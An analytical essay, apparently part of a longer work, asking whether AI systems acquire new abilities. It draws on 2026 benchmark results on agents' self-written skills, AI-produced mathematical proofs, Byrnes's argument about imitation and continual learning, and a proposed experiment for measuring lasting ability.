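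### Skills that agents write for themselves

A model can also gain an ability without changing its parameters, by writing down a method and using the notes later. Many AI agents now use "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of job, sometimes with programs and examples. People write most of these skills. If an agent could write equally good ones from its own experience, it would be acquiring abilities in a form that anyone can read.

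*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 realistic tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and cybersecurity, using 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills supplied by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task, agents had to find places at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without a skill, they improvised their own statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5%, a clear case of transfer, when they were given a skill that named the method the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to apply it.

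Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. In one session, the agent looked at the task and wrote a skill without solving it. In a fresh session, the agent then tried to solve the task with only that skill to help.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skill | Supplied skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
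| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agents' skills, reports a drop of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

The low scores are weaker evidence about the agents' ability to discover methods than they seem. When Li and colleagues examined some of the attempts in detail, they found that ten of twelve with Codex or Gemini CLI never opened or mentioned the self-written skills, so the skills' contents could not have affected the results. In another case, the first session had already produced and checked a correct result, but it had been instructed not to solve the task, and the attempt ended before it finished writing the skill.

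Some of the skills were bad. In a task about a scanned object, the agent's skill specified that the measurements were in millimetres, and the solver's answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark later accepted that interpretation as well. The clearest success was no better as evidence, because the skill listed the exact faults in the program that the solver had to repair and would have been little use for another task.

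The test was also unfair to the agents in a more basic way, because they had to write their instructions before trying the job. People usually write good instructions after doing a job several times and seeing what goes wrong. An agent that can learn only from experience would have had almost no experience to learn from.

*Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. In its tests on SkillsBench, the success rates were as follows:

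| Type of skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Improved automatically by Skill∞ | 60.7% |
| Supplied by people | 56.4% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written without this process | 42.9% |

The automatically improved skills led in software engineering, media and mathematics. Repeated improvement turned a disadvantage of about three points into a gain of fifteen, so the agents' earlier poor results with their own skills did not reflect a fixed limit.

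Supplied skills also help less outside controlled tests. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that their benefit shrank substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load and irrelevant ones were mixed in. An agent that improves a skill for a particular kind of task has an advantage because it doesn't have to find the right skill among thousands.

An agent's success with a skill it wrote doesn't show where the skill came from. The agent could have written down the Geological Survey's method because it had worked out how to estimate floods, or because it had read about the method in pretraining and needed several tries to remember that it applied. The skill would be equally useful either way, but only in the first case would the agent have acquired a method that no other system supplied.

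## Do AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 count?

If an agent solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it can't have read the solution during pretraining. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But a system can solve an open problem with other people's methods, so to apply the acquisition definition, we have to ask what each result added and what it drew on.

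### What the results added and drew on

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one-unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points. A grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives about 6*n*, because most points have twelve others exactly one unit away, four along the grid lines and eight at an angle to them (since 3² + 4² = 5²). Some still finer grids give more, but the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

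In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's description of the result as an infinite family of examples with a "polynomial improvement", meaning that the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>1+*δ*</sup> for some fixed *δ* greater than zero. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the work innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and added that people substantially improved on it within weeks. Mathematicians had already developed those ideas, so the model's own contribution was to find that they applied here. Still, Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that was "exciting in itself".

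The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns formulas that turn several numbers into equally many new ones by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch a small region around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, nearby points always stay distinct. The conjecture was that distant points must also stay distinct, so the formulas can always be reversed.

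Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains a counterexample that came from the AI model Fable. It replaces *x*, *y* and *z* with three new numbers:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Here *u* stands for 1 + *xy*. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the formulas have no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand, but finding such formulas is much harder. A formula of this degree has at most 120 coefficients, while 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel out. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the example. After Fable produced it, people worked out a geometric explanation for it.

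The Unique Games Conjecture implies, on the usual assumptions, that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. OpenAI released a proof in October, along with hundreds of other results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) published messages about it from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often use a code, which writes a message with enough repetition that a few spot checks can reveal an error. One such code, the long code, lists the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof used a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, rather than the long code or the short code.

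This code is a good candidate for a new mathematical concept, although the idea of using codes in such proofs came from people. It is hard to tell what else in the proof came from them. Moshkovitz found that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that many of the citations were irrelevant. Human researchers were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

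OpenAI also proved in October that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that physicists' theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force makes exact mathematical sense. This is half of a famous prize problem, and the other half, about the masses the theory predicts, remained open. Five experts examined the proof in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory, so the experts devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

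A missing citation makes it harder to trace what a system borrowed, but doesn't change how much it borrowed. The First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept private, and has referees score attribution separately from correctness. Scoring them separately is sensible, because the Yang–Mills proof is equally correct whoever thought of its main ideas. But on the graded reading of transfer, the model deserves less of the credit because the proof depends on earlier work.

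The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) expects an "arduous" journey before people understand the proof, so it will take time to find out which of its ideas are new.

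Three days later Anthropic released a proof of another old conjecture, VP≠VNP, which says that a certain quantity is much harder to compute than one that looks almost the same. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof established a weaker bound, which suggests that OpenAI had not simply copied Anthropic's. Under the acquisition definition, who published first does not matter.

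### A new proof is not yet a new ability

A system may produce a proof using only abilities it already has. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, mostly with a single prompt. If the model worked on each problem separately, solving one did not help it solve another. The results would then show how much mathematics the model could already do, but not that it learned anything.

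A test in physics has the same limitation. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected problems that other physicists had solved but never published. Each problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September the best models solved about 60% in preliminary tests, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set. The models could not have looked up the answers, but they may have learned all the methods from physicists. The higher score also seems to reflect a better model rather than one that had learned from its earlier attempts.

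The ability to find these proofs presumably came from training. Nobody could prove the Unique Games Conjecture before, so the model can't have copied that whole ability from a person. The experiments on reinforcement learning with smaller models left it unclear whether training often produces abilities that the sources lacked. The discoveries of 2026 are much stronger evidence that it does.

But a model might also prove new theorems without having any skill that mathematicians lack. It has read far more than any of them, never gets tired and can try many approaches at once. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture fits this explanation quite well, since someone who knows every branch of mathematics is more likely to notice that a distant one is useful. The new code fits it less well, because no amount of reading would have supplied it. (Both might still lie within the deductive closure of what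 people knew, but so would any other theorem.)

A lasting gain from the Jacobian counterexample would make it easier to find a second, essentially different one. If Fable has kept nothing from its earlier work, it will have to start over when asked for one in a new session. A mathematician who understands the geometrical explanation of the first counterexample has a better starting point, so people may have gained more lasting ability from the discovery than the model that made it.

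In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that mathematics aims at understanding as well as answers, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know next. Cohn is writing about people, but the point applies to machines too. A system that stores why a proof works, and not only the finished proof, may be able to answer questions beyond the one the proof settles.

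### What would convince a sceptic?

Long before these results, readers of Benson-Tilsen's dialogue with Demski asked him about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models suggest changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best versions. Its discoveries included a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because he thought this kind of progress came from working through a lot of algebra. He said that producing mathematical concepts originarily would be different, and a fairly strong sign of general intelligence.

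A reader later asked whether AI solutions to some of Erdős's lesser problems had changed his mind. He replied that they had changed it very little, because thinking of a concept that interests mathematicians is harder than proving something new. He said he would be surprised, even alarmed, if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and using them in further theory, but that even this might be less of a step towards general intelligence than it sounds.

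Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who promise to reconsider when AI does something dramatic, then ask for something else once it has. The complaint doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen's request for concepts, because he made it before AI solved any of the famous problems. His last reservation is less satisfactory, since it would let him dismiss the evidence he had asked for.

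By his main criterion, the results so far are promising but incomplete. The code in the Unique Games proof is a single concept, and almost nobody understood the proof when OpenAI released it. Moshkovitz suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, though she thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from "the aliens". If mathematicians start using the new code to prove other theorems, it will be fair to say that a model has contributed a concept. The same will be true if they find concepts in the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof and use them elsewhere.

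### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Even a model that invents concepts may not be able to build on them for long. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. His examples of real continual learning include AlphaZero and an earlier program that learned to play Atari games. Both permanently change their own settings as they play, build new skills on old ones, and improve without an expert to copy.

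Suppose developers train a network of the kind used in language models to predict the Atari program's moves as the program improves from random play over a million rounds. They then freeze the network's settings and let it play. The network may imitate quite well how the program played at some particular stage. But to keep improving as the program did, it would have to achieve with fixed settings what the program achieved by changing its settings a million times.

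An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program, including the one that was learning. Real networks can consider far fewer. Byrnes concluded that the only practical way to find out what a million rounds of learning produce is to run them, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

Byrnes applied this to an imaginary man called Joe. A language model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an existing branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubted that it could imitate Joe through years of building a new field that appears nowhere in the training data. He expected a group of human geniuses sealed off from the world for a century to develop entirely new sciences, but he did not expect this of language models with fixed weights, however much text they could process at once.

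Byrnes meant his argument to be narrow, and did not conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. The narrow argument seems right, since an imitator that has stopped learning has no obvious way to match a system that is still learning. It is less clear how much this matters for systems that do more than imitate.

### Three replies

Leading models also learn by reinforcement, so they don't only imitate. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes admitted that he had mixed several claims together, then defended a broader one, that no kind of training can teach a frozen network to stand in for a separate learning process that runs for millions of steps. This claim is less secure than his original argument, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for testing guesses and recording what it finds. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in much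 this way, without any change to its weights. Nobody knows how far such methods can go, but a few hours with a grid game involves far less learning than twenty years in a career.

Another reader asked why a model with a database doesn't count as learning continually, since the database might eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes answered that storing information is different from gaining knowledge, and that notes could not turn a fifteen-year-old into a world expert without twenty years of practice. He also predicted that a model learning a wholly unfamiliar science from a giant textbook in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) would not understand the subject well enough to criticise it or build on it.

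The acquisition definition partly supports each of them, since a system can keep an ability in its notes, but stored facts alone are not an ability. The proofs of 2026 count somewhat against Byrnes's prediction. The Unique Games proof depends on a new code, which no textbook described, throughout a difficult argument. The Riemann proof is much too long for the context windows of early 2026, so the models that wrote it presumably built on results they had stored earlier. Still, the models had probably learned most of the concepts in both proofs during training, so neither proof is quite the case Byrnes had in mind.

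The third reply was that developers could alternate between the two kinds of learning. A model would work something out in its context window and use the result to produce training examples. The developers would then train the model on these, so that it started the next round with the knowledge already in its settings. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI published a faster version, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of added settings for the model.

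Byrnes agreed that repeated retraining would be real continual learning, because the settings keep changing. But he doubted that a closed group of language models could get useful new concepts into their settings this way. When a reader mentioned a system that had improved at mathematics with the help of Lean, a proof checker, he objected that people made progress in mathematics long before they had such software. That is true, but using a checker does not disqualify a system under the acquisition definition, because the checker only tells it whether a proof is correct, not how to find one. Relying on a checker does limit the subjects in which the system can learn.

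Retraining also makes it unclear which system acquired the ability. If developers train a new model on proofs that an older one found, the new model gets its ability from another system, which is transfer. But if we count the sequence of models as one system, that system has retained its own discovery. The second description is more natural if the training material comes entirely from the models.

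### Continual learning in 2026

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published near the start of 2026, explains why developers freeze a model's settings before releasing it. A network stores what it has learned across all its settings, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new or by training a small set of added settings, but these methods work best for small changes. Otherwise, a model depends on its context window and notes it can look up.

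Some researchers have tried to change the networks themselves. In late 2025 Google published Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly in response to new information while others change slowly to preserve older knowledge. A model built this way, HOPE, did better than standard ones on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models were probably just forgetting a little less. To learn as people do, he said, a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, figure out what problem it was trying to solve, and take in the new information without losing the old. Nobody had demonstrated this.

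Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. By the autumn, a harness that preserved Astra's reasoning had helped it master the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those games don't test memory beyond a single game.

In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution for several years. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicted that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

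Patel's new forecast is not evidence that models have learned to learn continually, because it is equally compatible with models needing continual learning less than Patel had thought. A human employee has to learn most of a job by doing it, but a model that already knows as much as many experts may manage with good notes. If so, AI could transform research before it clearly met the acquisition definition.

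### An experiment on lasting ability

To find out whether a system can acquire a lasting ability by itself, testers would have to measure what it keeps from its own work. They could do it in mathematics as follows:

1. They choose a type of problem that nobody knows how to solve but for which a computer can check a proposed solution. They confirm that the system fails on a sample.
2. They let the system work on other problems of this type for a month, with the checker but without the internet or any help from people.
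3. They start a new session, in which the system has only what it chose to keep, whether in its settings or in its notes. They give it a hundred fresh problems.
4. They give the same hundred problems to a copy of the system that they saved before the month began, with the same amount of computing for each problem.

If the system now solves sixty of the problems and the copy solves five, the month of work made the difference. If both solve sixty, the system already had the ability and only needed more time than the first sample allowed. The problems are fresh so that a list of old answers would not help. They are also of a type that nobody can solve, because otherwise the system might spend the month recalling a method it had read about, as an agent might when it writes its own skills. The Einstein test would also rule out copying, but it would not show whether the system kept what it had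 learned.

The testers could then repeat the experiment for a second month, with harder problems that require the methods from the first. Byrnes's examples of real learners keep building on what they have learned, whereas a system's notes might become too long or too confused to use. AlphaZero would easily pass a chess version of the test, because a saved copy from before its self-play can barely play. A language model that passed only in mathematics would have shown more than AlphaZero, but it too would have learned with a program to mark its work. To meet the breadth clause, it would also have to pass in subjects where no program can mark its work, such as teaching a class or settling a dispute between neighbours.
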